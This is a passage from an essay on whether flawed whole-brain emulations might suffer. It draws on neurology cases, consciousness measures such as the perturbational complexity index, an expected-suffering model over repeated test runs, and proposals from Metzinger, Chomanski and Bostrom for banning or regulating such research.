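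The amygdala is therefore not necessary for fear, at least when the threat comes from inside the body. It may even restrain this kind of panic, since all three patients panicked but only three of the 12 healthy volunteers did. With so few people, the difference could be chance. If six of the 15 were going to panic regardless of amygdala damage, all three patients would be among them about 4% of the time. Another person with the same disease developed panic attacks outside any experiment, with palpitations, breathlessness and a fear of dying.

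Damage to only part of the amygdala can also strengthen an alarm. Terburg, Scheggia and colleagues (2018), in *The Basolateral Amygdala Is Essential for Rapid Escape*, studied five South Africans whose Urbach-Wiethe disease had damaged only the basolateral amygdala, which sends signals to the neighbouring central amygdala. Pictures rushed towards them on a screen, and they had to press a button in time to avoid an electric shock. The researchers measured how much this threat strengthened their blink at a sudden loud noise.

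In 14 healthy people, the blink was weaker when they had an even chance of escaping than when escape was impossible. In the five patients, it was equally strong in both situations. When the researchers used a drug to temporarily silence the same region in rats, the rats froze more and escaped less when they had to act fast. Terburg and colleagues conclude that the basolateral amygdala normally activates inhibitory cells in the central amygdala, which suppress freezing so that the animal can run. Stimulating this pathway in these rats restored their ability to escape.

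A blink or a rat's freezing is not a report of fear, but a modeller who assumed that half an amygdala would produce half as much fear could be badly wrong.

### One gene, extreme pain or none

The gene SCN9A is the clearest example of a component that can fail in opposite directions. It codes for a sodium channel in the nerve cells that detect injury. The channel amplifies small electrical changes, helping the cell reach its firing threshold.

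In 2006 James Cox and his colleagues described members of three families from northern Pakistan who had never felt pain. Each had two broken copies of the SCN9A gene and so made no working channel. They could feel touch and warmth, and their intelligence was normal. One boy earned money by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals, and he died before his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof. Nesse's argument would predict such a death in someone who cannot feel pain.

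Other mutations in the same gene make the channel open too easily, so nerve cells fire when there is no injury. People with these mutations can develop inherited erythromelalgia, in which warm weather, exercise or wearing socks can cause severe burning pain in the feet and hands.

The parents in Cox's families each had one broken copy of SCN9A and felt pain normally, so losing one of the two copies does no obvious harm. One faulty copy is enough to cause erythromelalgia, though, because the leaky channels excite the cell even when normal channels are present. If alarm circuits in general tolerate losses of function better than gains, small errors would cause more pain than numbness. One gene is weak evidence for that, and mild losses of pain may be missed because people who have them rarely see a doctor.

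The same mutation can also have opposite effects in different cells. In 2006 Anthony Rush and his colleagues put a mutant sodium channel from a patient with erythromelalgia into two types of rat neuron. It made injury-detecting neurons easier to excite, but it made neurons of the sympathetic system, which controls functions such as blood flow, harder to excite. The mutant channel raised the resting voltage of both types, which disabled most of the other sodium channels in the sympathetic neurons. The injury-detecting neurons have an additional type of sodium channel that keeps working at the higher voltage.

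The same error in every cell of an emulation could make some circuits overactive and others quiet. Whether the fear and pain circuits became overactive or quiet would depend on the other ion channels in their cells, which an electron microscope doesn't show.

### Which errors would unmask an alarm

Weakened inhibition is the error most likely to release fear or pain, as Yaksh's rats show. The cortex may be able to readjust if all its inhibition is slightly weak. Fear and pain circuits may not, because some of their inhibition comes from distant regions that don't necessarily respond when those circuits become more active.

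Added noise has a similar effect, provided the alarm can still reach its threshold. Modellers may add noise deliberately, by replacing the input from missing long fibres with random spikes at the right average rate. Random spikes fluctuate in ways the original signals didn't, and some fluctuations would push an alarm over its threshold.

Weaker neural drive should usually reduce distress, as in people with no working SCN9A channels, who can't feel pain. Missed excitatory synapses and missing neuromodulators would both weaken drive. An emulation with no serotonin couldn't become helpless the way rats do. But serotonin also carries part of the brainstem's control over pain, so leaving it out could prevent helplessness while making pain worse. Losing excitation can also increase distress if the cells that lose it are inhibitory, like those through which the prefrontal cortex restrains the raphe.

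The effect of a missing nucleus depends on which one it is. Without the rear hypothalamus, a cat can't produce organised rage. A person missing the whole amygdala may lose most fear of external threats but still panic. If only the basolateral part is missing, defensive reflexes become stronger.

The order in which people build the parts of an emulation could matter as much as the errors. The hypothalamus and brainstem are small compared with the cortex, so a team might well finish accurate versions of them first and then attach a partial or faulty cortex. The result would have roughly the same parts as Cannon and Britton's cats. A cortex built without a hypothalamus or brainstem would lack their circuits for rage. It might still feel pain, since stimulating the posterior insula, part of the cortex, hurts.

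## What must still work for an error to be suffered

A fear or pain circuit that fires in a faulty emulation causes suffering only if the rest of the emulation can turn its activity into an experience. Suffering seems to need at least three working parts: a brain state that supports consciousness, a system that makes experiences feel good or bad, and links between the two. The best argument for silence starts from this requirement, since an error that breaks any of the three would prevent suffering.

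Suppose errors leave each of the three parts needed for suffering working in half of copies, and that the parts fail independently. All three then work in 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, of copies. If suffering needed five such parts, the figure would be about 3%. Fewer copies than this would actually suffer, because something must also set off the distress. Pleasure presumably needs the same parts, so errors should make it rarer too.

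But the parts probably don't fail independently, and even if each part still works in half of all copies, other assumptions give quite different answers.

| Assumption | Copies in which all three parts work |
|---|---|
| The parts fail independently | 12.5% |
| As above, but the brain has two separate systems for valence | 19% |
| As above with one system, counting only copies known to be conscious | 25% |
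| Half the copies are good (each part works 80% of the time) and half are poor (20%) | 26% |
| One fault decides whether all three parts work | 50% |

A missing neuromodulator could be such a shared fault, since it might put the whole brain to sleep or leave all of it running. Differences in scan quality would also make the parts succeed or fail together. Engineers would presumably repair or discard copies that never wake, which would also raise the figure.

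The calculation also assumes that a broken part does nothing. But the faulty sodium channels in inherited erythromelalgia cause more pain than healthy ones, so a broken valence system could make everything feel bad.

### Pain that doesn't bother the patient

People with pain asymbolia seem to have lost only one of the three parts. In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman who could tell sharp from dull all over her body but wasn't bothered by pain. Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*, quotes their description, in which she never pulled her arm back with any force or tried to avoid the examiner pricking and pinching her. Doctors have reported only about 30 cases since, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and his colleagues described six more patients,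 five of whom didn't react to spoken threats either. The patients seemed unable to learn to protect themselves.

In 1965 the neurologist Norman Geschwind proposed that damage to the posterior insula cuts the connection between the cortex that registers a painful stimulus and the amygdala, which gives it emotional force. If he was right, people with pain asymbolia feel pain without being distressed by it because this connection is broken. An emulation could lose the same connection if a few of the brain slices it was built from were torn in the wrong place.

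Gerrans points out a problem with this kind of account. Researchers usually tie the distress of pain to the anterior insula, but the damage in asymbolia is usually in the posterior part. He develops a suggestion by the philosopher Colin Klein that the patients no longer feel the pain as their own. On this view, suffering also requires a working model of the self, built partly from signals about the state of the body. That would strengthen the argument for silence, especially for an emulation without a realistic body.

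Other patients have lost the distress of pain but kept its outward signs. Surgeons used to treat some chronic pain by lobotomy, which cuts connections to the front of the brain. Patients said afterwards that the pain was as intense as before but no longer troubled them. Their automatic reactions to a painful stimulus were intact and often exaggerated. A copy's emulated body might therefore flinch even if the pain doesn't distress the copy.

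Distress can also occur when there is no injury to detect. Gerrans cites studies of chronic back pain with no specific cause, which found unusual activity in brain regions associated with emotion but not in those that register touch and damage. So an emulation could lose the pathway that detects injury and still feel pain.

The strongest evidence against a fragile valence system comes from a man known as Roger, who still found pain unpleasant after extensive brain damage. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, tested him 27 years after a viral infection had destroyed 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala. If those regions produced the unpleasantness of pain, he should have had something like asymbolia, in which people feel pain but are not bothered by it.

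The researchers put one of his hands into water at 0°C on four separate days. A curtain hid the tank, and nobody told him whether the water would be cold or warm. He rated how strong the pain was on two of the days and how unpleasant it was on the other two. His ratings were 10 out of 10 on three days and 8.7 on the fourth. He shouted, his heart rate rose, and he pulled his hand out after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. In warm water he reported no pain and joked with the researchers.

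Feinstein and colleagues conclude that the missing regions aren't necessary for pain to feel bad and may normally help control it. They also note that nobody had replicated Berthier's finding, and that damage to the posterior insula and the neighbouring cortex sometimes causes agonising pain instead, which led one patient to kill himself. Damage to the same area can apparently remove the unpleasantness of pain or cause pain with no outside source. The painful outcome is far more common, judging by the rates of central pain after stroke, but people who don't mind pain have little reason to complain to a doctor.

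Roger is one man, and the comparison group's average age was 29, while he was 55. His brain also had decades to reorganise, which Feinstein and colleagues think probably explains why his pain still feels bad. An emulation with fixed synapses couldn't reorganise, so one with Roger's damage might feel less than he does, or nothing unpleasant at all.

Sandberg suggested to Live Science that experimenters could give emulated animals virtual painkillers. In people, a low dose of morphine mainly reduces activity in the amygdala, anterior insula and cingulate cortex, according to a study that Gerrans cites. Roger had lost nearly all of that tissue and still found ice water unbearable, so a virtual painkiller that only switched off those regions might not work. A simulated opioid would have to act on the rest of the brain too, and the emulation would need opioid receptors in the right places.

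### What happens when consciousness fades

The conscious state seems easier to lose than the valence system. Under deep anaesthesia, and in most severe epileptic seizures, people have no experience that they can report afterwards. The cortex can still be active, but its activity becomes uniform, so that distant regions do much the same thing or stop affecting one another in varied ways.

Researchers disagree about how anaesthetics do this. *The Consciousness of Pain* describes two main hypotheses. The drugs may interrupt loops between the thalamus and the cortex, or they may block feedback from one cortical area to another, which arrives at the outermost branches of large neurons, close to the brain's surface. Either kind of connection would be easy to break in an emulation, because a copy of a block of cortex may have no thalamus, and tracing software is likely to make mistakes on thin branches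 far from the cell body.

The perturbational complexity index, which Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and their colleagues introduced in 2013, measures how varied the activity of a cortex can be. A doctor holds a coil against the patient's head and sends a brief magnetic pulse into the cortex while electrodes on the scalp record the response. The doctor repeats the pulse, typically more than 100 times, because a single response is too noisy to read. Software then works out where in the cortex the currents came from and keeps only the activity that reliably stands out from the activity before the pulse.

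This leaves a grid of ones and zeros. Each row is a place in the cortex, each column is a moment within the first 300 milliseconds, and a one means that the place was responding at that moment. The software measures how hard the grid is to compress, using an algorithm related to the one behind zip files. The algorithm reads along a string and starts a new piece each time it meets a sequence that hasn't appeared before. It splits a string of 16 zeros into two pieces, 0101010101010101 into three, and 0110100010111001 into seven. The software then adjusts for the proportion of ones to give a score that in practice lies between 0 and 1.

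A response gets a high score only if it spreads and differs from place to place. A response that stays in one place, or spreads everywhere in the same form, produces a simple grid. Random firing doesn't raise the score much, because noise varies from pulse to pulse and the software discards it. An emulation full of meaningless activity therefore wouldn't get a high score just because it was active.

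*Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) describes how earlier researchers chose the threshold of 0.31 by measuring healthy people, and brain-injured people who could communicate, in different states. Everyone scored above 0.31 when awake, when dreaming and under ketamine, an anaesthetic that often produces vivid experiences. They scored below it in dreamless sleep and under three other anaesthetics. The researchers knew the dreamers had been conscious because they described their dreams afterwards.

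*Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* quotes original score ranges of 0.19 to 0.31 for patients in a vegetative state and 0.32 to 0.49 for minimally conscious patients, who show occasional but definite signs of awareness. Because the ranges nearly touch, a small systematic error could move a copy from one to the other without changing much else. Nobody knows whether the copy's experience would change with its score.

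The index also works on brains smaller than ours and with electrical instead of magnetic pulses. In *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation*, Arena, Comolatti and colleagues (2021) stimulated rats' brains through electrodes inside the skull. The responses were highly complex when the rats were awake and much simpler under the anaesthetics propofol and sevoflurane. Modellers could therefore run the same test on a rat and on an emulation of that rat and compare the scores. They could also stimulate every part of the emulated cortex, which doctors can't do in patients. In Sinitsyn and colleagues' study, half of the patients could be tested at only one site, so some patients' true scores may have been higher.

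Using 0.31 as a pass mark for emulations is harder to justify. The figure comes from beings who could later say whether they had been conscious, and a faulty copy may never be able to. The choice of threshold should also reflect how bad each kind of error would be. Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) judge in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* that wrongly believing an AI system isn't conscious would be worse than wrongly believing that it is, which would support a lower pass mark. The test also carries a risk, because a hundred pulses two seconds apart take more than three minutes, and a copy that can suffer may do so during that time.

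### Silent patients who may be aware

An emulation that does nothing may still have experiences, because behaviour needs more than experience does. To act, a person must also understand the situation, decide to respond, and have a working route from the decision to the muscles. During surgery, patients often receive a drug that paralyses their muscles, and occasionally the anaesthetic fails and the patient is awake and in pain but unable to move.

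Sinitsyn and colleagues tested 11 patients who opened their eyes but showed only reflexes. Four of them scored above 0.31, in the same range as the minimally conscious patients, although the standard bedside examination had found no difference between these four and the other seven. After six months, one of the four had begun to show signs of awareness and two hadn't improved. The researchers didn't know what had happened to the fourth.

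A high score suggests only that a brain is capable of consciousness. More direct evidence comes from asking unresponsive patients to imagine something, such as playing tennis, and looking for the matching brain activity. In 2024 Yelena Bodien and her colleagues reported that 25% of patients who didn't respond to commands at the bedside (60 of 241) could follow them in this way. But only 43 of 112 patients who did respond at the bedside passed the same test, so a negative result is weak evidence that a patient is unconscious.

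The three-part calculation leaves out the ability to communicate, because suffering doesn't need it. If that ability also works half the time and fails independently of the other three parts, a mute copy has the same 12.5% chance of being able to suffer as any other copy. If instead half the copies are good and half are poor, muteness is a sign of a poor copy, and the chance that a mute copy can suffer falls from 26% to about 11%.

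Usefulness is also a poor guide to whether an emulation has experiences. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* describes an imaginary emulation, Emma, who is at first so incoherent that it is unclear whether she is conscious. After much adjustment, her thinking resembles that of a dreaming or psychotic person. She still can't do useful work, but she plausibly has fragmentary emotions and conscious thoughts. An engineer who looked only at her work would see failure at both stages. Anyone who repairs a badly broken copy may have to take it through this middle stage, in which it has regained experience but not control.

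### Seizures and abnormal activity

Sandberg took abnormal activity as a sign that an emulation feels nothing, but he was less sure about activity resembling a seizure. The evidence from epilepsy supports his doubt.

*Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* reports that people lose consciousness in seizures with very different levels of activity. In absence seizures, where a person stares blankly for a few seconds, activity in the frontal and parietal cortex falls. In the stiff first phase of a generalised convulsion, it rises far above normal. These seizures may share a loss of variety in brain activity. Recordings from inside the skull show that consciousness fades in temporal and parietal lobe seizures as distant areas become too synchronised. When the review appeared in 2013, nobody had published measurements of how complex the brain's response to a pulse is during a seizure. If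 the pattern holds, runaway activity throughout an emulated cortex would lead to silence.

A seizure that stays in one part of the brain can leave the patient aware. According to *Consciousness alteration in focal epilepsy is related to loss of signal complexity*, temporal lobe seizures alter consciousness in 60 to 80% of patients. The others remain aware, and for some of them the seizure consists mainly of fear. One explanation for the loss of awareness is that the seizure disrupts coordinated activity in the association cortex, which combines information from many sources. Another, the network inhibition hypothesis, is that the seizure spreads to deep structures that shut down the brain's arousal systems, so the rest of the cortex falls into something like sleep.

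If patients lose consciousness during seizures mainly through network inhibition, a copying error could remove that protection. An emulation without the deep structures, or without the connections to them, could have a seizure in its amygdala and stay awake throughout. I think this is one of the more worrying faults an emulation could have, because the seizure would produce fear and the rest of the emulation would be copied accurately enough to feel it.

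Abnormal activity also doesn't reliably mean unconsciousness. Children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, have large, slow brain waves that doctors associate with deep sleep and coma, yet they are awake and behave purposefully. *High-voltage, diffuse delta rhythms coincide with wakeful consciousness and complexity* reports that their brain activity is complex despite these waves. An engineer who compared only the size and rhythm of the waves with a healthy recording would wrongly classify these children as unconscious. A difference between an emulation's activity and the original brain's is therefore weak evidence for silence unless the emulation's activity is less complex.

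### Feeling without a cortex

All of these measures assume that consciousness depends on the cortex. The neuroscientist Björn Merker disputed this in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007). He argued that the upper brainstem combines information about an animal's surroundings, its body's needs and its possible next actions, and that this is enough for a simple form of experience, to which the cortex adds detail and reflection.

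Merker's best-known evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly. In this condition most of the cortex dies before birth, usually because its blood supply fails, and fluid fills the space. Merker spent a week with several of these children and their families. The children were awake and alert. They smiled and laughed during play, fussed and arched their backs when something upset them, and seemed to prefer certain people, toys and tunes.

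He also used an experiment that James Sprague published in 1966. Cats that had lost much of the cortex on one side ignored everything they saw on the opposite side. They began to respond again when Sprague damaged the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure, on the side opposite the first damage. The first operation had left a working visual system suppressed, and the second removed the suppression. So a function that disappears with the cortex may still exist in lower brain structures, and a second error in an emulation could restore a function that the first seemed to have abolished.

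Jaak Panksepp came to a similar view by stimulating the brains of animals. Weak currents in certain brainstem and hypothalamic sites produced fear or rage, and animals learned to switch the current off. Rats that lost their cortex soon after birth still played with each other. In 1969 Blaine Nashold and his colleagues stimulated the midbrain of patients with severe pain, and some reported terror. Those patients had an intact cortex, though, so their reports don't show that the brainstem alone could have produced the feeling.

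If Merker and Panksepp are right, the argument for silence is much weaker. Jackson thought that widespread damage removes the highest functions first, and the capacity to suffer would then be among the lowest functions and so among the last to go. The cats that raged after Cannon and Britton removed their cortex might really have felt rage. The three parts would also be much less independent. If one small region holds the conscious state, the valence system and the links between them, a single error would usually spare or damage all three, and the figure would be closer to 50% than to 12.5%.

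People who think experience requires a cortex reply that children with hydranencephaly often keep some of it, usually towards the back of the brain, and much of the thalamus. These children's brains also developed without the rest of the cortex, so other regions may have taken over its functions. Adults who lose most of their cortex suddenly, for example after a cardiac arrest, usually end up with their eyes open and no sign of awareness. An emulation would copy a brain that developed with a cortex, so these adults seem the better comparison. But the lack of behavioural signs can't show that they experience nothing.

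Coma after small lesions in the upper brainstem is equally ambiguous. It would follow if the brainstem produced consciousness, but also if the brainstem only kept the cortex awake, as a power supply keeps a computer running without doing the computing.

Cortical theories also differ from one another. According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed and Stanislas Dehaene developed, information becomes conscious when a network centred on the frontal and parietal cortex broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. Joseph LeDoux and Richard Brown argued in 2017 that fear is a conscious feeling only when higher cortical areas represent the person as being afraid, and that the circuits for freezing and fleeing work without feeling. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory equates consciousness with how much a physical system's parts affect one another as a whole.

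These theories were made for brains, but each has fairly clear implications for two unfinished emulations.

| View | Accurate brainstem, badly faulty cortex | Accurate cortex, no brainstem |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstem (Merker, Panksepp) | Can suffer, but can't describe it | Feels nothing |
| Global workspace | Reacts without experience | Can suffer if modellers supply the input that keeps the cortex awake |
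| Higher-order (LeDoux and Brown) | Shows defensive reactions without feeling fear | Can feel fear if it represents itself as afraid |
| Integrated information | Feels nothing on an ordinary computer | Feels nothing on an ordinary computer |

The last row has the same answer twice because, in Tononi's theory, experience depends on the hardware, not the software. An ordinary computer has a physical structure quite unlike a brain's, whatever program it runs, so on this theory even a perfect emulation would have almost no experience. The perturbational complexity index grew out of Tononi's work, yet an emulation could score well above 0.31 on it and still not be conscious according to the theory.

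Roger's case fits both the brainstem view and the cortical theories. His brainstem and thalamus were largely intact, but so was the main part of the cortex that registers touch and pain. Feinstein and colleagues scanned him during painful stimulation to find out which regions he was using, but he couldn't keep still enough for the scans to be usable.

I think the evidence from adults favours the view that anything as elaborate as human despair or dread needs the cortex. The evidence is much weaker for raw pain and fear, because Merker's children with hydranencephaly are hard to reconcile with that view. The complexity index can't settle the question, because it mainly measures the cortex's response to a magnetic pulse. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (Ziemann, Bai and colleagues, 2026) notes that the pulse excites the surface of the brain more strongly than deeper structures,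 and that severely damaged cortex may not respond at all. A child with hydranencephaly would probably score zero where the cortex is missing, even while laughing.

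## Estimating the risk across a series of test runs

Developers won't get an emulation right at the first attempt. They will run a version, look at what went wrong, change it and run it again, perhaps thousands of times. How much suffering this causes, if any, depends on the whole series of runs. A simple estimate multiplies five quantities:

expected suffering = number of runs × chance of experience × chance of distress given experience × intensity × subjective duration

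In a hypothetical series, a team does 100,000 runs, each lasting two hours from the copy's point of view. One run in 100 involves any experience, one in 10 of those is distressing, and the distress is half as intense as the worst pain a person can feel. The team should expect 100 distressing runs and 200 hours of distress, equivalent to 100 hours at the worst intensity, even though an engineer might reasonably call the 0.1% chance of distress in any single run safe.

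Large numbers of runs are realistic because software is easy to copy. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* treats fast, exact copying as one of the most basic features of software. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that two runs of the same program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one, other things being equal. Programmers often rerun a saved state many times to find a fault, and on this view each rerun repeats whatever the copy felt, while on the opposite view an exact repeat adds no experience.

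The 1% chance of experience could mean that one faulty copy in 100 is accurate enough to feel anything, or that someone is 99% sure no software can feel anything. The expected amount of suffering is the same, but the risk is very different. In the second case, there is a 99% chance of no suffering and a 1% chance of 10,000 distressing runs. Spreading the work over many runs doesn't even out that risk, because whether software can feel has the same answer for every run.

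Bostrom and Shulman define subjective duration as time on the clock multiplied by the speed of the computation. Early emulations will probably be slow. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* cites a simulation of a cerebellum with about 68 billion neurons that ran 600 times slower than the activity it modelled. An emulation left running overnight for 12 hours at that speed would live through 72 seconds. At a million times human speed, which Ars Technica mentions as a possibility, the same night would last almost 1,400 years. Speed doesn't affect subjective duration if developers fix the length of a run in simulated time, so the main concern is a fast emulation that someone forgets to stop.

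Not everyone agrees that subjective time is the right measure. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether the length of a good or bad experience should be measured in subjective or objective time. Intensity is harder to measure because nobody has a unit for it. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, suggests first counting "negative self-model moments", the shortest moments in which a system experiences a bad state as its own, although he accepts that intensity must also be included. For now, the formula is better for comparing two ways of testing the same emulation than for estimating how much suffering either would cause.

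### Which runs developers keep

The formula also gives the wrong result if distressing runs last longer than the others, because multiplying averages ignores the correlation between distress and duration. Developers could easily create this correlation by stopping runs that look broken and continuing those that look alive. The numbers in this table are invented too.

| Result | Runs | Length of each run | Total hours |
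|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 900 | 1 minute | 15 |
| Runaway activity | 80 | 1 minute | 1.3 |
| Lifelike but distressed | 15 | 100 hours | 1,500 |
| Lifelike and calm | 5 | 100 hours | 500 |

Of the 1,000 runs, 15 (1.5%) are distressed. Developers who keep only the lifelike runs keep 20, including all 15 distressed ones, so 75% of the runs they keep are distressed. The average run lasts about two hours, so multiplying 1,000 runs by 1.5% and by two hours gives 30 hours of distress. The true total is 1,500 hours, 50 times as much, because the distressed runs last 100 hours on average.

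This selection effect is an inference, and nobody seems to have published it in this form. A copy probably needs a good deal of working machinery to suffer and much of the same machinery to look lifelike, so a test for one tends to select for the other.

The risk depends on the ratio of distressed to calm copies among the 20 lifelike ones. The 980 failed runs make the project look safe but provide no evidence about that ratio, and the three-to-one ratio used here has no evidence behind it either. If lifelike copies were distressed about as often as stroke patients are depressed, about 5 of the 20 would be distressed, and the total would be around 500 hours. That is still far more than the averages suggest.

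Developers might also notice distress and stop those runs. A company that wants to sell emulations has good reason to prefer calm ones, so selection could favour calm copies later on, but it probably won't early on. A team that has just seen its first lifelike activity after hundreds of failures will want to keep watching, and a restless or agitated copy may look more alive than a still one.

Metzinger describes a related danger in a footnote. He expects unavoidable suffering to become commercially attractive as soon as it helps AI systems learn faster, because it would motivate them reliably, across many tasks, and in a way they couldn't switch off. Developers would then be selecting for suffering because it was useful, whereas in the table it is a by-product of selecting for something else.

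### Repairing a copy step by step

Repair can create distress even in a copy that starts out silent. Hoffman and McGlashan's speech network, for example, hallucinated only when most, but not all, of the connections being pruned were gone. Restoring those connections one at a time, starting from none, would take the network through the hallucinating stage.

The imaginary emulation Emma goes through something similar. She begins as an average of thousands of people's brains and needs several million years' worth of processing to reach her dreamlike stage, then another million or so to reach coherent thought. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* doesn't present her as typical, and allows that most emulations might exist too briefly to go through everything she does. But the stage that plausibly contains confused experience is very long, and the engineers can't avoid it.

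*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers are very unlikely to emulate a whole brain without first emulating many parts or aspects of one. Some of those partial emulations might not speak, think or learn.

Developers can decide how often to test. Suppose a copy needs 100 repairs, and 30 of them leave it in the partly working range. A team that tests after every repair makes 30 runs in that range, and a team that tests after every tenth repair makes three. But when something changes, the second team won't know which of the ten repairs changed it.

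### Virtual painkillers

Sandberg told Ars Technica that virtual painkillers could be "way better than real painkillers", because a programmer can leave out the signals that correspond to pain. The article objects that this assumes pain is an animal's only source of suffering.

Even for pain, the remedy depends on where the error is.

| Error in the copy | Result | Would leaving out signals from injury-detecting cells help? |
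|---|---|---|
| Sodium channels in those cells open too easily | Burning pain with no injury | Yes |
| Inhibition in the spinal cord is too weak | Light touch hurts | Not enough, because touch signals cause the pain |
| Part of the thalamus is missing | Central pain, as after a stroke | No, because the pain starts in the brain |
| Scattered errors make the posterior insula fire | Pain with no stimulus | No, for the same reason |

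The virtual painkiller works best when the pain begins in the simulated body. It works least well against structured errors inside the brain, where removing more input might make the pain worse, since central pain often follows the loss of normal sensation.

Fear is harder to remove. The three patients without amygdalae panicked when they breathed carbon dioxide, and losing only part of the amygdala seems to strengthen defensive reflexes. Researchers don't agree on which circuit to switch off to prevent despair, or whether there is a single circuit. An emulation that feels no pain could still feel terror or hopelessness.

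Leaving pain out also prevents developers from checking the rest of a rat emulation by comparing its behavior with a real rat's. Pain changes what an animal does, so an emulation that feels none should behave differently even if everything else is right. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) doubts that a system could keep the function of pain without the subjective suffering.

Metzinger offers a broader version of the same idea, naming four conditions that any system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, be able to represent things as bad for it, and be unable to experience its own states as mere representations. He calls this last condition transparency, by analogy with a window that you look through without seeing the glass. Someone in pain can tell themselves that pain is only a signal in the brain, but it doesn't feel like a signal.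 Metzinger argues that engineers could prevent a system from suffering by reliably blocking any one of these conditions.

That may be a good plan for a machine designed from scratch. An emulation copies a brain that already meets all four conditions, so its makers would have to break something on purpose and hope that it broke completely. A partial break could be unpleasant. People with depersonalisation disorder feel detached from their own thoughts and body, as if they were unreal, and most of them find it distressing. Metzinger's claim is about systems whose entire self-model has lost its transparency, and a copying error is unlikely to cause such a complete loss.

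### A ban until 2050

Metzinger's main proposal is a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He argues that nobody can calculate the risk, because we have no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that applies to hardware other than brains. He thinks it's wrong to take such a risk when the harm could be enormous and irreversible. He wants governments to fund research on the problem in the meantime, and the ban could end early or continue past 2050 depending on the results.

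A ban would prevent harm from random, structured and systematic errors alike, including those nobody has thought of, because no emulation would run. But it would also stop the comparisons between running models and living brains that reveal systematic errors. Better microscopes and software could greatly reduce missed synapses and missing regions by 2050. A wrong rule for converting a synapse's size into its strength might remain when the ban ended, although experiments on living tissue could correct some such rules.

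It's also unclear what the ban would cover. A team that emulates a small block of visual cortex can say in good faith that it isn't knowingly risking consciousness. Metzinger draws the line at deliberately creating an artificial conscious self, however rudimentary. That would probably allow emulating the block of cortex but not a whole mouse. He also admits that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be the first to produce it.

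*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls the proposed moratorium unsound as formulated and traces it to a category error common in discussions of AI. Whether or not that charge holds for AI in general, it is hardest to defend for emulations, because they copy the organ that produces suffering in people. Chomanski objects on practical grounds that banning emulations would give up their benefits and might leave the work to unscrupulous people on a black market.

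Metzinger also assumes that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Someone who weighs them equally would count the five calm copies in the table as well as the 15 distressed ones, and might reach a different answer if the proportions were reversed.

### Lawsuits, inspectors and animal licences

Chomanski would rather regulate emulations than ban them, but he doesn't trust a single regulator. He cites studies in which reporting laws and child protection investigations made no difference to children's wellbeing, and the lack of solid evidence that research ethics boards protect study participants. Instead, he proposes that protection agencies compete for emulated people, who would earn money to pay them and switch agencies if served badly. Emulated people might also choose their citizenship, so that countries would compete for their taxes.

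A badly damaged copy can't do any of this. It may be unable to work, compare agencies or understand that it has a choice. Chomanski sets accidental suffering aside before he makes his proposal, by supposing that developers have found ways to limit and detect it. His agencies are meant to protect against cruel or selfish owners, not copying errors.

Two of his other suggestions fit faulty copies better. For emulated animals, which can't sign contracts, he would let outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. That would give outsiders a reason to look for suffering copies, but also to hope that they find some. He also suggests liability insurance as a check, and an insurer might well require limits on the number and length of test runs. In a footnote, he adds that if the emulation is the same person as the original, people could sign up with an agency before their scan. They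 could presumably also specify when to stop a run, as patients now refuse certain treatments in advance. This would work even if the copy woke up unable to speak.

Chomanski also discusses Sandberg's idea of protecting emulations with encryption and tamper-resistant hardware. Encryption would stop strangers from altering a copy, but it would also stop them from noticing its distress. Bostrom and Shulman want to inspect private computers instead. Their inspector would be a digital mind with full access that reports any crime it finds and then forgets everything else. Such an inspector could examine a mute copy without waiting for a complaint, if it knew what to look for.

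The rules for animal experiments are the most developed model for regulating such research. *The Interests of Digital Minds* (Bostrom, 2018) describes the British system, which requires a licence for each project, researcher and laboratory, and requires each project to justify its harm by its expected benefit. Researchers must follow the "three Rs": replace animals where possible, reduce the number they use and refine their methods to cause less pain. Bostrom thinks something similar might guide research on digital minds, but cautions that digital minds may differ from animals in many ways.

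The three Rs match the quantities in the formula fairly closely. Reduction limits the number of runs, and refinement lowers intensity and duration. Replacement could mean testing a circuit alone before running it inside a whole brain. But these rules were developed for animals, and the cost of buying and feeding animals already discourages waste, whereas an extra run of an emulation may cost almost nothing.

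Animal protection rules also have gaps in the species they cover. Asimov Press expects the first emulations to be of fruit flies or fish larvae, with mice and humans later. The British rules protect vertebrates and cephalopods but not flies. The American Animal Welfare Act, as Chomanski notes, excludes laboratory rats and mice, although other federal rules cover them in publicly funded research.

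One British licensing category seems especially useful for emulations. It covers work done entirely under general anaesthesia, on an animal that never wakes up. Developers could likewise keep a copy in a state like deep anaesthesia and check its cells and local circuits against recordings from anaesthetised animals. That would expose many errors in synaptic strength before the copy was ever awake. However, many anaesthetics work by strengthening inhibition, so a copy whose inhibition is too weak might stay awake at the usual dose. Developers would need to confirm that the copy was anaesthetised with a measure such as the complexity index, which they would also be using outside the conditions it was made for.

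### Recognising distress outside the normal range

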